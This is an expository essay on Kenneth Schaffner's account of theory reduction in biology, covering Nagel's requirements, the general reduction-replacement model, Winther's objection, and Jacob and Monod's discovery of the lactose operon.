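# Schaffner on partial reduction: from complete derivation to patchy explanation in biology and in neural network circuits

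## Who Schaffner is and what was at stake in reducing biology

Kenneth F. Schaffner is an American philosopher of science and physician who has written since the 1960s about how biology relates to chemistry and physics. His central topic is reduction, which means explaining the claims of one theory or field by those of another, usually one about smaller parts. He developed one of the most detailed models of complete reduction, and also argued that molecular biologists were not trying to achieve it. He later argued that biology mostly yields partial explanations, which combine facts about genes, cells and whole organisms. Research on artificial neural networks, the trained computer models behind current AI systems, now produces similar explanations. An analyst picks out a small part of a network, called a circuit, and argues that it accounts for some of the network's behaviour on certain inputs.

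A case from bacteria shows why reduction is hard to pin down. *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose only when the sugar is present. The genes for those enzymes sit side by side on the bacterium's DNA, in a unit called the lactose operon. A protein called the repressor blocks the genes by binding to a nearby stretch of DNA that works as a switch. When lactose enters the cell, a sugar made from it binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA. By the time *On the Reduction of Genetics to Molecular Biology* (1979) appeared, geneticists had also worked out the complete sequence of chemical letters in two of the operon's genes. If biologists know the molecules behind a trait in this much detail, have they reduced its biology to chemistry?

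In one sense they plainly have. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account of reduction dominates this discussion, wrote that once scientists know the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur, they have an explanation of headaches (a passage cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*). By that measure the operon looks like a success. But Nagel also set formal conditions for reducing one theory to another, and the 1979 paper argues that these conditions do not even apply to the operon, the example from genetics that ought to fit them best. The paper concludes that there is only a partial reduction, "in the sense of token-token reduction". Roughly, each particular event involving the operon is some particular molecular event, whether or not anyone can match the general concepts of genetics with those of chemistry.

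### What the dispute is about

Everyone in this debate agrees that the bacterium contains only molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) uses the name ontological reduction for the claim that every organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, and treats it as the default view among philosophers and biologists today. Vitalism, the doctrine that forces outside physics and chemistry govern living things, is now largely of historical interest. In *Reductionism in a Historical Science* (2001), the philosopher Alex Rosenberg likewise says that antireductionists accept that the physical and chemical facts fix all the biological facts. He says they reject a claim about explanation, along with the research advice that reductionists draw from it.

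The contested claim is that what biologists know about cells, organisms and inheritance can be derived from, or explained by, what they know about molecules. This claim about knowledge does not follow from the claim that organisms are made of molecules. Someone could have a complete and true list of the molecules in a cell and their locations, and still be unable to tell from it which of them make up a gene, or why the offspring of two tall pea plants are sometimes short. The advice to study living things at the lowest possible level is also a separate matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a biologist can believe that organisms are made of molecules and doubt that molecules are always the best place to look, because research confined to the lowest level may miss features that appear at higher levels.

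"Lower" and "higher" refer to levels, which are ranks in an ordering of wholes and their parts, from social groups down through many-celled organisms, cells, molecules and atoms to elementary particles. Hüttemann and Love, in *Reduction*, trace this picture to the logical empiricists, a mid-twentieth-century school that preferred to treat questions about the world as questions about the logical structure of scientific theories. If each level has its own science, the sciences stack up like the layers of a cake, and one can ask whether each science explains the one directly above it. The theory that does the explaining is the reducing theory, or T1, and the theory it explains is the reduced theory, or T2. Philosophers of biology have argued most over the example in which T1 is molecular genetics and T2 is classical genetics, the theory of inheritance that grew out of Gregor Mendel's experiments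 with peas.

Much of biology relies on interlevel explanations, whose parts lie at several levels, such as genes, cells, circuits of nerve cells and behaviour. Schaffner has several times used the example of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that many laboratories study. In an abstract from 2000, reproduced in the online directory PhilPeople, he describes how several groups had begun to link the worm's behaviour to genes, neural circuits and the molecular processes in those circuits. He adds that behaviour belongs to the organism, since the whole worm moves and mates. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt distinguishes this sort of work from what he calls successional reduction, which relates a newer theory to the older one it succeeds, as Einstein's mechanics succeeded Newton's. Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, counts both as legitimate, but they have different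 purposes, and using one word for both has caused a good deal of confusion.

Kaiser, a philosopher of biology, explains that philosophers saw genetics as the test case for reducing biology to physics in general, because molecular biology was growing so impressively. The logical empiricist Paul Oppenheim and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had described in 1958 what such a reduction could achieve. If theories about parts entailed theories about wholes at every level, scientists could in principle do without the laws of the higher sciences and explain the same observations with those of the lower ones. Biology would then have no principles of its own, only convenient summaries of chemistry. The opposite fear, or hope, was that biology would turn out to be wholly autonomous, with explanations that don't depend on molecules at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice between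 these extremes as a false dichotomy, which seems right because the lactose operon fits neither.

The earlier history of genetics had already offered some support to each side. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, recount how Walter Sutton showed in 1903 that meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, explains Mendel's law of segregation. Each egg or sperm receives just one chromosome of every matching pair, so it carries just one of the parent's two copies of a gene. This is the kind of result a reductionist hopes for, because a pattern of inheritance follows from facts about the parts of cells. T. H. Morgan's fly laboratory then found that genes have physical places on chromosomes. That discovery showed that another Mendelian law, independent assortment, is false as a general claim, because two genes on the same chromosome do not pass to the offspring independently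 of each other. Since facts about chromosomes corrected classical genetics as well as explaining part of it, anyone who proposes to derive classical genetics from molecular biology first has to say which version of it they mean.

### Nagel's two requirements

Nagel (1901–1985) came to the United States from Bohemia at the age of ten and spent most of his career at Columbia University in New York, according to the encyclopedia article *Ernest Nagel* (2006). In *The Structure of Science* (1961) he treated reduction as a special case of explanation, and explanation as deduction: to explain something is to derive it from laws together with statements of the particular conditions. Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, writes the bare idea as

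T1 ⊢ T2

where the sign in the middle means that T2 follows logically from T1. Nagel assumed that both theories already exist as explicit laws in a definite vocabulary, and then set two requirements. The first is connectability. If T2 contains terms that T1 lacks, some added assumption must link them. Statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave, does not contain the word "temperature", so a physicist who wants to derive the laws of heat from it needs a statement that ties, say, the temperature of an ideal gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The second requirement is derivability: given such links, the laws of T2 must follow from those of T1 by deduction.

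Hüttemann and Love use the wave theory of light as their example. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism does not include the term "light". Physicists linked the two theories by establishing that light waves are a kind of electromagnetic wave, and the wave theory's laws about how light travels then seemed to follow from Maxwell's equations. Winther notes that derivability implies connectability, but not the reverse. A dictionary that pairs every term of optics with a term of electromagnetism does not by itself yield any law of optics. Nagel called a reduction homogeneous when the two theories share their terms, which makes the links trivial, and heterogeneous when they do not, as is clearly the case with genetics and chemistry.

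The sequence of two bacterial genes falls well short of these requirements. It is a particular fact about one organism, whereas Nagel wanted laws. The terms of classical genetics, such as "gene" or "dominant", would also need molecular counterparts that hold in general, not only in the lactose operon. Independent assortment illustrates a further obstacle. When a newer theory corrects an older one, the two contradict each other, and nobody can validly deduce a false law from true premises. Schaffner set out to solve this last problem with what he came to call the general reduction-replacement (GRR) model, in which scientists derive a corrected version of T2.

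### Schaffner's career and main texts

Schaffner learned the subject from Nagel, who was his major advisor at Columbia. The University of Pittsburgh's *Kenneth F. Schaffner*, an online curriculum vitae, lists a first degree in physics and philosophy from Brooklyn College in 1961 and a doctorate from Columbia in 1967. He taught in Chicago until 1972 and then moved to Pittsburgh, where he chaired the Department of History and Philosophy of Science in the mid-1970s while editing the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Around the same time he met Jack Myers, a diagnostician at Pittsburgh's medical school whose team was building Internist I, an early computer program for diagnosing patients. According to *Practical implications*, an article in the school's magazine, Pitt Med, the two worked together on patients who show the symptoms of several diseases at once, and designed a course on diagnostic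 reasoning for second-year medical students.

In 1981 Schaffner enrolled as a medical student at the university where he taught, and he received his medical degree in 1986. After that he increasingly drew his examples from medicine. He held chairs in medical humanities and philosophy at George Washington University from 1991 to 2005, then returned to Pittsburgh with an additional appointment in psychiatry. He also worked on the genetics of behaviour and mental illness and joined a World Health Organization group on the classification of mental disorders. Tidy reductions are especially hard to find in psychiatry, because its disorders are defined by what patients do and report, while the suspected causes range from genes to upbringing.

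The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Kenneth F. Schaffner* runs to more than twenty items and is far from complete. Nine texts mark the course of his thinking about reduction:

- *Approaches to reduction* (1967) compares four existing accounts of reduction and proposes a more general one.
- *The Watson-Crick model and reductionism* (1969) takes up the double-helix model of DNA.
- *The Peripherality of Reductionism in the Development of Molecular Biology* (1974) argues that biologists did not follow a straightforward reductionist strategy in important cases.
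- *Reductionism in Biology* (1976) presents the model again and considers how it applies to biology.
- *Discovery and Explanation in Biology and Medicine* (1993), his most comprehensive book, draws its examples chiefly from immunology, human genetics, neuroscience and internal medicine.
- *Genes, Behavior, and Developmental Emergentism* (1998) turns to genes, development and behaviour.
- *Reduction: The Cheshire Cat Problem and a Return to Roots* (2006) contends that sweeping reductions in biology are largely a myth and that patchy explanations are what remains.
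- *Ernest Nagel and Reduction* (2012) goes back over his teacher's model and its later defenders, to judge by an anonymous reader's notes, *Schaffner, Kenneth* (2013).
- *Behaving* (2016) is a book on behavioural and psychiatric genetics, a project that he had already brought to a Pittsburgh fellowship in 2003.

Schaffner defended the model of complete reduction while recognising that it did not describe biological research, so this list does not show a young logician giving up his belief in complete reductions after studying real biology. The paper on laboratory practice came out in 1974, two years before the defence of the model, and the 1976 paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference held in 1974. Near the start of the 1976 paper, Schaffner says that the model is "an ideal standard for accomplished reductions" and does not describe the research programmes of molecular biologists.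 He adds that he had recently argued that a research programme built on the model would not represent such advances as the Watson-Crick model of DNA or the operon theory. His critics knew that this was his position. The philosopher David Hull quoted the remark about the ideal standard in the opening paragraphs of *Informal Aspects of Theory Reduction*, his reply at the same symposium.

Schaffner's interest in practice goes back even further. In 1972–73 he held a National Science Foundation grant to study how biologists discovered and justified the operon theory. In a 1969 article on theories and explanations in biology, he had already praised the fruitful interaction of classical, evolutionary and molecular approaches to how organisms adapt to temperature, and insisted that biological descriptions do not compete with chemical ones (passage on PhilPeople). That is close to his later account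 of interlevel explanation. Philip Kitcher, who denied that molecular biology had reduced classical genetics, seems to have seen Schaffner's work as one continuous project. In *1953 and All That*, Kitcher (1984) describes Schaffner's articles as the most sophisticated attempts at a defensible reductionism, and lists the 1974 paper with those of 1967, 1969 and 1976.

The two positions are compatible because the model specifies what a finished reduction has to contain, while the 1974 paper describes what researchers were aiming at when they made their discoveries. Similarly, someone can know exactly what a valid proof is and still think that mathematicians rarely find theorems by writing one out line by line. Over the decades, Schaffner did change his estimate of how often science meets the model's standard. By 2006 he thought complete reductions were rare even in physics, and he put most of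 his effort into describing fragmentary ones, though he kept three conditions from the earlier models for judging them.

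## How a complete reduction is supposed to work

Schaffner's general reduction-replacement (GRR) model keeps Nagel's two requirements, links between the terms of the two theories and a deduction that uses them. It differs from Nagel's in what comes out at the end. Winther writes the schema as

{T1, {reduction functions}, {initial conditions}} ⊢ T2*

Everything to the left of ⊢ is a premise. In Schaffner's main example, T1 is molecular genetics. A reduction function is a statement that a term of the reduced theory refers to the same things as some expression of the reducing theory. The initial conditions are particular facts and background assumptions that the deduction requires, for example that the organism is healthy and growing at a normal temperature. T2* is the corrected reduced theory, a revised version of classical genetics that stays close to the original.

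The original theory, T2, does not appear in the formula. Schaffner relates it to T2* by a separate comparison, which he calls informal, and he asks for "approximate equality, close agreement, and strong analogy" between the two. Winther puts T2 and its acceptable revisions into a set, K = {T2, T2*, T2**, …}, whose members all count as versions of one theory. If T2 needs no correction, T2* is T2 and the schema becomes Nagel's. This is one reason Schaffner could present the schema in *Approaches to reduction* as a general one, with Nagel's account as one of its special cases.

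### Why the output is a corrected theory

Independent assortment is false as a general law, so true premises cannot yield it. They could yield a more careful law, in which genes on different chromosomes assort independently while genes close together on one chromosome tend to be inherited together. That law belongs to T2*, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, has to make better predictions than T2. Schaffner also wanted T1 to explain why T2 had worked as well as it did. Independent assortment had worked because breeders often happened to study genes on different chromosomes, or so far apart on one chromosome that they behaved as if they were independent.

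Molecular research also changed the vocabulary of genetics, as in Schaffner's example of the word "gene", which Endicott recounts in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*. Until the late 1950s, geneticists defined a gene as the smallest piece of a chromosome that can mutate, the smallest piece that can change places with its counterpart on the matching chromosome, and the piece responsible for a unit of character. They assumed that all three definitions picked out the same thing. But the pieces that can mutate or change places are shorter stretches of DNA than the pieces responsible for characters. In the 1960s geneticists therefore began to call the three units mutons, recons and cistrons, and only cistrons play roughly the part of Mendel's genes. Anyone who wants to link "gene" to DNA must first decide which of these the word stands for, and that decision already revises T2.

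The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that what philosophers had called reductions were really cases in which a new theory replaced an old one. "Mass" does not mean the same in Einstein's physics as in Newton's, and Feyerabend thought no statement could link terms whose meanings differ so deeply. Schaffner answered him with the corrected theory, T2*. The reduction functions connect T1 to T2*, and they require only that the linked expressions refer to the same things, which expressions with different meanings can do. The old theory then needs only to resemble T2*.

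Schaffner accepted that some theories get replaced, and he later extended the model to cover them. Endicott describes the result as a continuum. At one end, T2* is so similar to T2 that scientists keep the entities in T2, such as genes. At the other end, the similarity is too weak to keep them. For example, eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and nothing in modern chemistry is similar enough to phlogiston to count as a corrected version of it. For such cases, Schaffner asks that T1 account for the old theory's "experimental arena", meaning its associated experimental results. Modern chemistry can explain why a candle goes out in a sealed jar without referring to phlogiston. In cases between the two ends, scientists keep an adequate part of the old theory and drop the rest.

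Philosophers disagree about where classical genetics falls on this continuum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Ruse and David Hull argued in the 1970s that molecular genetics had replaced it. Wimsatt argued that when scientists revise a theory repeatedly, a long enough series of successful reductions adds up to a replacement, because each version can closely resemble the one before while the last has little in common with the first.

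### Dominance in molecular terms

Schaffner's 1976 paper includes a reduction function for "dominance", a central term of classical genetics. Suppose a plant has a gene for petal colour that comes in two versions, P and p. P is dominant over p if plants with one copy of each look like plants with two copies of P. Breeders can establish dominance without knowing anything about molecules.

Schaffner first links the words for things, so that a gene is a certain stretch of DNA. He then treats a predicate as the class of things it applies to, and requires that the classical and the molecular expression pick out exactly the same class. In Winther's notation each reduction function has the form

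term of T2* = function (term of T1)

and the match has to be one-to-one in both directions with nothing left over. The molecular term can be a long combination of simpler ones. For dominance, Schaffner combined the notions of a DNA sequence and an amino acid sequence (the order of building blocks in a protein) with the relation "chemically causes". Applied to the petals, a function made from these parts would run roughly as follows: P is dominant over p when P's DNA sequence chemically causes the amino acid sequence of a working pigment enzyme, p's DNA sequence does not, and plants with both sequences make pigment just as plants with two copies of P do.

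Invented numbers can illustrate the deduction. Suppose each copy of P yields 50 units of working enzyme and each copy of p yields none. Suppose also, for simplicity, that petals turn purple if they contain at least 30 units and otherwise stay white.

1. T1 supplies the general chemistry: DNA sequences determine amino acid sequences, and an enzyme with the right sequence turns a colourless substance into pigment.
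2. The initial conditions supply the yield per copy, the 30-unit threshold and a normal plant in other respects.
3. It follows that plants with two copies of P have 100 units and make pigment, plants with one copy have 50 units and make pigment, and plants with none make no pigment.
4. The reduction functions translate this result into the language of genetics: P is dominant over p.
5. If each parent passes on either of its two copies with equal chance, a cross between two mixed plants gives on average one PP, two Pp and one pp among four offspring, so three purple plants for every white one.

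The last line is Mendel's ratio, but the 30-unit threshold was an initial condition that neither DNA sequence contains. If the petals needed 60 units, the result would be different.

| Plant | Working enzyme (invented units) | Petals if 30 units suffice | Petals if 60 units are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 100 | purple | purple |
| Pp | 50 | purple | white |
| pp | 0 | white | white |

In the last column the mixed plants look like pp plants, so p is now dominant over P, although both DNA sequences and both amino acid sequences are unchanged. The cells must also switch the gene on, the colourless substance must be present, and the enzymes that make it, which depend on other genes, must work. Winther points out that Schaffner simply assumes that dominance depends only on the production of amino acid sequences from DNA, and that other causes and changes in the background will not disturb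 it. Winther cites criticisms of this assumption by the philosopher of biology Sahotra Sarkar, among others.

A further difficulty is that dominance can arise in more than one way. Suppose again that 30 units of enzyme are enough, but that the enzyme works only when two of its protein chains join up, and that a third version of the gene, q, produces a faulty chain that spoils any pair it joins. In a plant with one P and one q, half the chains are faulty. If they pair at random, only a quarter of the pairs have two sound chains, which leaves 25 units of working enzyme instead of 100. The petals stay white, so q is dominant over P. A breeder would call both versions dominant, but P was dominant in the first example because one copy makes enough enzyme, whereas q is dominant because it ruins enzyme that the other copy makes.

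Critics of the model, including Hull, Rosenberg, Kitcher and Sarkar, objected that classical terms and molecular arrangements do not match one-to-one. One molecular arrangement can correspond to different classical terms in different surroundings, and one classical term can correspond to many molecular arrangements. None of these critics denied that each particular case of dominance is some particular molecular process. Schaffner could reply that the molecular side of a reduction function may be as complicated as necessary, so it could list every route to dominance and the conditions for each. But the two sides would apply to exactly the same cases only if the list were complete, and nobody has a complete list. As Winther notes, Hull also complained that dominance was practically the only reduction function Schaffner ever supplied.

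Several of the same critics doubted that molecular biology could serve as T1 at all. It does not seem to consist of a small body of laws, and the explanation in the petal example relied mostly on facts about one kind of plant.

### Winther's objection

The objections so far dispute Schaffner's assumptions about biology. Winther grants those assumptions for the sake of argument but claims that the model still fails, because T2* would have to meet two incompatible requirements. The corrected theory must stay close to T2, or it would no longer be a version of classical genetics. Schaffner insisted in 1993 that traditional genetics is "corrected and enriched" and not radically reanalysed. The corrected theory must also match T1 term by term, which on Winther's account forces it to be close to molecular genetics.

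Meeting both demands would be easy if T1 and T2 were similar to begin with, but then the reduction would hardly be worth having. Nagel had already observed that the difficult cases are those in which a theory about one sort of thing has to absorb a theory about apparently quite different things. Classical and molecular genetics arose separately and have their own key concepts and ways of stating results. Winther calls this a large conceptual distance. If it behaved like distance on a map, his argument would come down to a fact about triangles:

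distance(T1, T2) ≤ distance(T1, T2*) + distance(T2*, T2)

If both distances on the right are short, the distance on the left cannot be long.

In the petal example, a geneticist could define dominance in T2* as the case in which one working copy makes enough enzyme. That definition has a neat molecular counterpart, but it excludes q, which any breeder would call dominant. If she keeps the breeders' meaning instead, she has no neat counterpart. Winther says that when a reduction function looks simple, the complexity has moved into further reduction functions that nobody has written down, into the initial conditions, or into the step from T2 to T2*. In the petal deduction, much of it moved into the threshold.

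Winther grants Schaffner simple one-to-one functions between T1 and T2*, but argues that a problem then arises in the step that corrects T2 to T2*. He thinks earlier critics missed this problem because they asked whether T2 itself could be derived from T1, and Schaffner could always answer that he had never claimed it could.

Winther considers three ways out. One is to deny that the distance is large. Schaffner sometimes wrote as if reduction functions connected the two original theories. But if they did, all the earlier objections about missing one-to-one matches would apply directly. And before anyone can write such functions, a philosopher has to put classical genetics into a tidy form with a fixed list of basic terms. Winther suspects that this tidying already relies on knowledge of molecules, so that the theory being connected is T2* under the name of T2. He allows that some pairs of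 theories may be far enough apart to be interesting and close enough for both demands to hold, but he expects them to be rare.

Another way out is to let T2* differ more from T2. This requires a new standard for how similar they must be, and if the standard is loose enough, T1 itself might count as a version of T2. The remaining option is to relax the deduction. Winther rejects it because logic has strict rules about what counts as a deduction, particularly for a logical empiricist. That seems too quick. *Nagel on reduction* (Sarkar 2015) defends much of Nagel's model but argues that logical deduction has to give way to a broader class of inferences that allow approximation, with genetics as one of its two cases. A philosopher who isn't committed to strict deduction can take this route, but gives up some of the model's precision.

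The other half of Winther's argument also has a gap. A one-to-one match between terms concerns what the terms refer to, while the distance between two theories, as he describes it, concerns their concepts, history and style of statement. Two expressions can refer to the same things and still belong to very different ways of thinking, as "light wave" and "electromagnetic wave" once did. So a match with T1 need not bring T2* conceptually close to T1, and the triangle need not close. The argument still works in the case of dominance, because the classical term covers molecular processes that have little in common, but it is less convincing as a proof that the model fails wherever two theories are far apart.

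It is also hard to tell how far the argument applies because "close" is undefined, a problem Hull and Sarkar had both raised. Hull held that similarity of content cannot decide what counts as the same theory, because the content of science changes too fast and too irregularly. He proposed to identify theories by descent, much as a family stays the same family while its members change. On that view, a corrected theory could differ greatly from the original and still be a later stage of it. Sarkar objected that Schaffner has no account of the relation between T2 and T2* that holds across different contexts, let alone a formal one. A model that relies only on formal criteria therefore cannot determine when a reduction has taken place. This objection seems right to me in substance, because a scientist who had derived a T2* could not tell from the model whether she had reduced classical genetics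 or replaced it.

### The model as an ideal

Schaffner expanded on his earlier remark about an ideal standard in his 1993 book, in a passage quoted in Faucher's *What's behind a smile?* (2006). He wrote that the GRR model is useful as a "systematic summary and regulatory ideal", and warned against confusing it with the process by which scientists gradually connect two theories. A regulatory ideal guides an activity whether or not anyone fully meets it. Hull had read the model similarly in *Informal Aspects of Theory Reduction*, as a formal relation between tidied-up theories that leaves out how they developed over time.

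This answers the complaint that biologists don't carry out derivations, and Schaffner also thought the ideal was useful. He compared his model with the causal-mechanical (CM) account, on which reduction explains a phenomenon by lower-level mechanisms without deriving one theory from another. Faucher reports Schaffner's worry that the CM account hides the points where someone has to identify a thing at one level with a thing at another. In the petal example, a biologist can say that the enzyme makes the petals purple and feel that she has explained dominance. If she tries to fill in the schema, she has to write down what "dominant" refers to, and she notices that she needs a threshold.

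The reply is weaker against Winther, whose paper came out sixteen years later. Scientists can approach a standard they never reach, as long as its parts do not conflict. If a better match with T1 always makes T2* less like T2, scientists cannot use the ideal to decide which to sacrifice. Whether this trade-off always occurs depends on the gap in Winther's argument, and perhaps on the case.

*Who's afraid of Nagelian reduction?* (2010) defends Nagel's general approach, arguing that its supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions, and that none is a decisive objection. Schaffner became less hopeful about finding examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the view that classical genetics was being reduced and that a full derivation would eventually follow. At a Paris conference on reduction and emergence, however, he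 remarked that the GRR model is better suited to fully axiomatised sciences, whose claims all follow from a stated list of basic principles, and that there don't appear to be any. Faucher doubts that Schaffner had changed his mind about the model, which had always been a reconstruction. He thinks Schaffner had become less optimistic about systematic reductions in biology and medicine.

### A version for mathematical biology

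Winther proposes rebuilding Schaffner's account for the parts of biology that now consist of explicit mathematical models, where scientists do try to derive one model from another. His version would replace logical relations between sentences with mathematical relations between models.

His main example is the gene regulatory network, a model of how genes switch one another on and off. In the simplest kind, each gene is either on or off, and its next state depends on the present states of certain genes. One such rule, for a network of four genes, is

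x1(t + 1) = x2(t) NAND x4(t)

which means that gene 1 will be off at the next step only if genes 2 and 4 are both on now. With four genes there are 2⁴ = 16 possible states of the whole network. Other models use amounts that change continuously. The biologist Brian Goodwin proposed an early one in 1963, in which a gene's RNA copy leads to a protein, the protein leads to a small molecule, and the small molecule acts back on the gene. For a single loop, with m, p and s as the amounts of RNA, protein and small molecule, the equations are

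dm/dt = a1·r(s) − b1·m

dp/dt = a2·m − b2·p

ds/dt = a3·p − b3·s

Each line gives the rate at which one amount changes. The a terms are rates of production and the b terms are rates of breakdown. The function r describes how strongly the small molecule affects the gene. In the common case of repression, more of the molecule means less new RNA.

In the rebuilt account, a network model of this kind is T1. T2 might be a description in words of how the parts of a flower form in order. T2* would be a mathematical model of the same development, like those biologists have made for the growth of mammalian teeth and the branching of flower clusters. A reduction function now links variables, parameters or equations in the two models. The deduction becomes a derivation, or what Winther calls an embedding, in which the model of the tooth or flower is part of the larger mathematical structure of the network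 model.

Schaffner's original model combined two kinds of reduction that Winther separates. A mathematical reduction derives one set of equations from another, as when physicists recover Newton's mechanics from Einstein's, and need not involve parts and wholes. A part-whole reduction explains what a system does by what its parts do, with or without equations. Reducing a model of tooth growth to a network of genes would achieve both.

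Winther also hopes that mathematics could supply the missing measure of closeness. Two models might count as closer the more variables or laws they share. Researchers could then check whether two theories fall in the middle distance where both of Schaffner's demands can hold. Winther does not work out such a measure or carry out a full derivation. He thinks mathematical reductions may also turn out to be only partial, and he leaves open whether biology will ever have one unified mathematical structure.

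The proposal suits fields where both levels already have equations. Where the higher level is still described only in words, somebody has to turn a statement such as "the petals form inside the sepals" into a mathematical model before the derivation can start. This is the step from T2 to T2* again, and a measure of distance between mathematical models can't be applied to a verbal description.

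## Why reduction was peripheral to laboratory work

The GRR model sets out what a finished reduction contains, and Schaffner never claimed that biologists were working towards one. In *The Peripherality of Reductionism in the Development of Molecular Biology* (1974), he argued that in important cases they had not followed a straightforward reductionist strategy. His strongest claim was that François Jacob and Jacques Monod used methods that were more biological than chemical when they worked out the operon theory at the Pasteur Institute in Paris around 1960.

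### What the 1974 paper claims

Schaffner argued that reduction was a peripheral aim for scientists while they were developing some of the main theories of molecular biology. A biologist with this aim would start from an existing theory, such as classical genetics, look for chemical counterparts to its terms, and try to derive its laws from chemistry. Schaffner did not claim that nobody ever had this aim or that it is always a bad one. He left open when in research the aim would make sense, because he thought the answer required a deeper account of scientific growth than philosophers could yet give.

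Schaffner also did not deny that biology is reducible. He noted that molecular biologists regard organisms as nothing but chemical systems, and concluded that detailed research on organisms would in the long run agree with his model's requirements.

Schaffner also made the weaker claim, that the strategy was not straightforwardly reductionist, about James Watson and Francis Crick's work on the double helix. Their methods seem at least as chemical as biological. They relied on X-ray photographs of DNA fibres and on the known shapes of the molecule's parts, and they built models out of metal and card. But they were looking for a structure, not for premises that would entail Mendel's laws. The link to heredity came when they saw that each strand could serve as a template for a new partner.

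Some evidence counts against Schaffner's thesis. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who in 1968 described molecular biology as part of an effort to describe living cells "in chemical and physical terms". Olby remarks that they listed physics, chemistry and mathematics, but not biology, as the sciences whose concepts it drew on. These experts plainly had a reductionist ambition of some kind. Schaffner's thesis is compatible with that ambition only if "reductionist" has the demanding sense of his model, since a scientist can want to describe a cell chemically without wanting to derive one theory from another. The operon is a better case for him because even the everyday methods used to study it were largely those of genetics.

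### How Jacob and Monod found the operon

In his 1965 Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, Jacob recalled the attics of the Pasteur Institute as the home of a new discipline. Biologists were finding simple material to study in microorganisms and moving closer to physics and chemistry. Jacob's group, under André Lwoff, specialised in the genetics of bacteria and their viruses. Monod was studying why *E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzyme that splits lactose only when lactose is present. Many biologists supposed that the cell already contained an inactive form of the enzyme and that lactose activated it.

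Monod and his colleagues ruled this out mainly with biochemical experiments. They tested synthetic compounds similar to lactose and found some that triggered production even though the enzyme could not split them. Others were easy for the enzyme to split but triggered little or nothing. So lactose did not start production by being split by the enzyme. In 1955 they grew bacteria on radioactive sulphur, which cells build into their proteins, and then moved them to ordinary sulphur before adding a trigger. The new enzyme contained almost no radioactivity, so the cells had built it from scratch rather than converting an older protein.

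These results showed that the cell makes new enzyme on demand, but not how it controls production. To find out how, the group studied mutants. Some could not make the enzyme because of a fault in a gene labelled z. Others made it with or without lactose because of a fault in a gene labelled i. There were two obvious explanations for the effect of the i fault. The faulty gene might produce a substance that acts like lactose, so that the cell behaves as if the sugar were always there. Or the healthy i gene might produce a substance that blocks z, and the mutant might lack that substance.

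Arthur Pardee, a visitor from California, joined Jacob and Monod to decide between these explanations by mating bacteria. A donor bacterium can pass a copy of its genes to a recipient, and hardly any of its other contents cross over. The experiment went as follows:

1. The donors had healthy i and z genes, but made no enzyme because there was no lactose. The recipients had faulty copies of both genes, and made no enzyme because z was faulty.
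2. The donors passed their healthy genes to the recipients, and within minutes the recipients began to make enzyme at a high rate, still without lactose.
3. After an hour or so they stopped, unless the experimenters added a compound that triggers production.
4. When the experimenters swapped the roles, so that the faulty genes entered healthy cells, no enzyme appeared without a trigger.

Both explanations predict the early burst, because a healthy z gene will start working either in a cell full of a lactose-like substance or in a cell with no blocking substance. The later halt rules out the first explanation. If the recipients' faulty i genes had been producing something like lactose, they would have continued to do so, and the cells would have kept making enzyme. Production stopped, so the newly arrived healthy i gene must have been making a blocker, which took time to build up. Jacob and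 Monod called it the repressor.

Jacob and Monod reasoned that if the repressor acts at a particular place on the DNA, a mutation there should free only the genes attached to that place from repression. They found mutants of this kind and labelled the place o, for operator. To test the idea, they used bacteria carrying an extra piece of DNA with second copies of the relevant genes. In the table below, a plus sign marks a healthy copy, a minus sign a faulty one, and oᶜ an operator that the repressor can no longer bind properly.

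| Main chromosome | Extra piece of DNA | Enzyme without lactose | Enzyme with lactose |
|---|---|---|---|
| i+ o+ z+ | none | no | yes |
| i− o+ z+ | none | yes | yes |
| i− o+ z+ | i+ o+ z− | no | yes |
| i+ oᶜ z+ | i+ o+ z− | yes, at a lower rate | yes |
| i+ oᶜ z− | i+ o+ z+ | no | yes |

A healthy i gene on the extra piece of DNA restores control over a z gene on the main chromosome, so the i gene's product must travel through the cell. But a faulty operator frees a healthy z gene from control only if both are on the same piece of DNA. The operator therefore behaves like a switch attached to the genes rather than a gene for a substance that travels.

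Jacob had seen a similar pattern in a virus that can lie dormant in *E. coli*. When a donor passes the dormant virus to a recipient that has never carried it, the virus becomes active, multiplies and kills the cell. If the recipient already carries a dormant copy, the incoming virus stays dormant. This makes sense if the dormant virus also produces a repressor, which cells that have never carried the virus lack. Although the sugar enzyme and the virus have little in common chemically, Jacob and Monod could treat them as two cases of the same arrangement.

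### Why a chemical derivation would not have helped

In their long 1961 paper, Jacob and Monod thought that the repressor was probably RNA, but Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it in 1966 and showed that it is a protein. The operon theory's main claims survived this correction because the evidence in the table depends on what the repressor does and hardly at all on what kind of molecule it is. Anyone who had tried to derive the theory from chemistry in 1961 would have needed a premise about the repressor's chemistry, and the best guess available was false.

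A better guess about the chemistry would not have helped much either. The open question was which gene controls which, whether it does so by starting or blocking, and where it acts. Many different chemistries could produce the same arrangement, and mating experiments can test for the arrangement without settling the chemistry. There was also no finished theory of enzyme control to derive, because researchers were still constructing the theory that a reduction would have to take as T2.

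Biochemistry still played a major part in the work. Every "yes" and "no" in the table depends on a chemical measurement of enzyme, which the group made using a colourless compound that turns yellow when the enzyme splits it. The sulphur experiment had already ruled out the main rival idea. Schaffner's phrase is a comparison, and it seems fair as a description of the reasoning that led from mutants to the repressor and the operator, but it would be misleading if applied to all the laboratory work.

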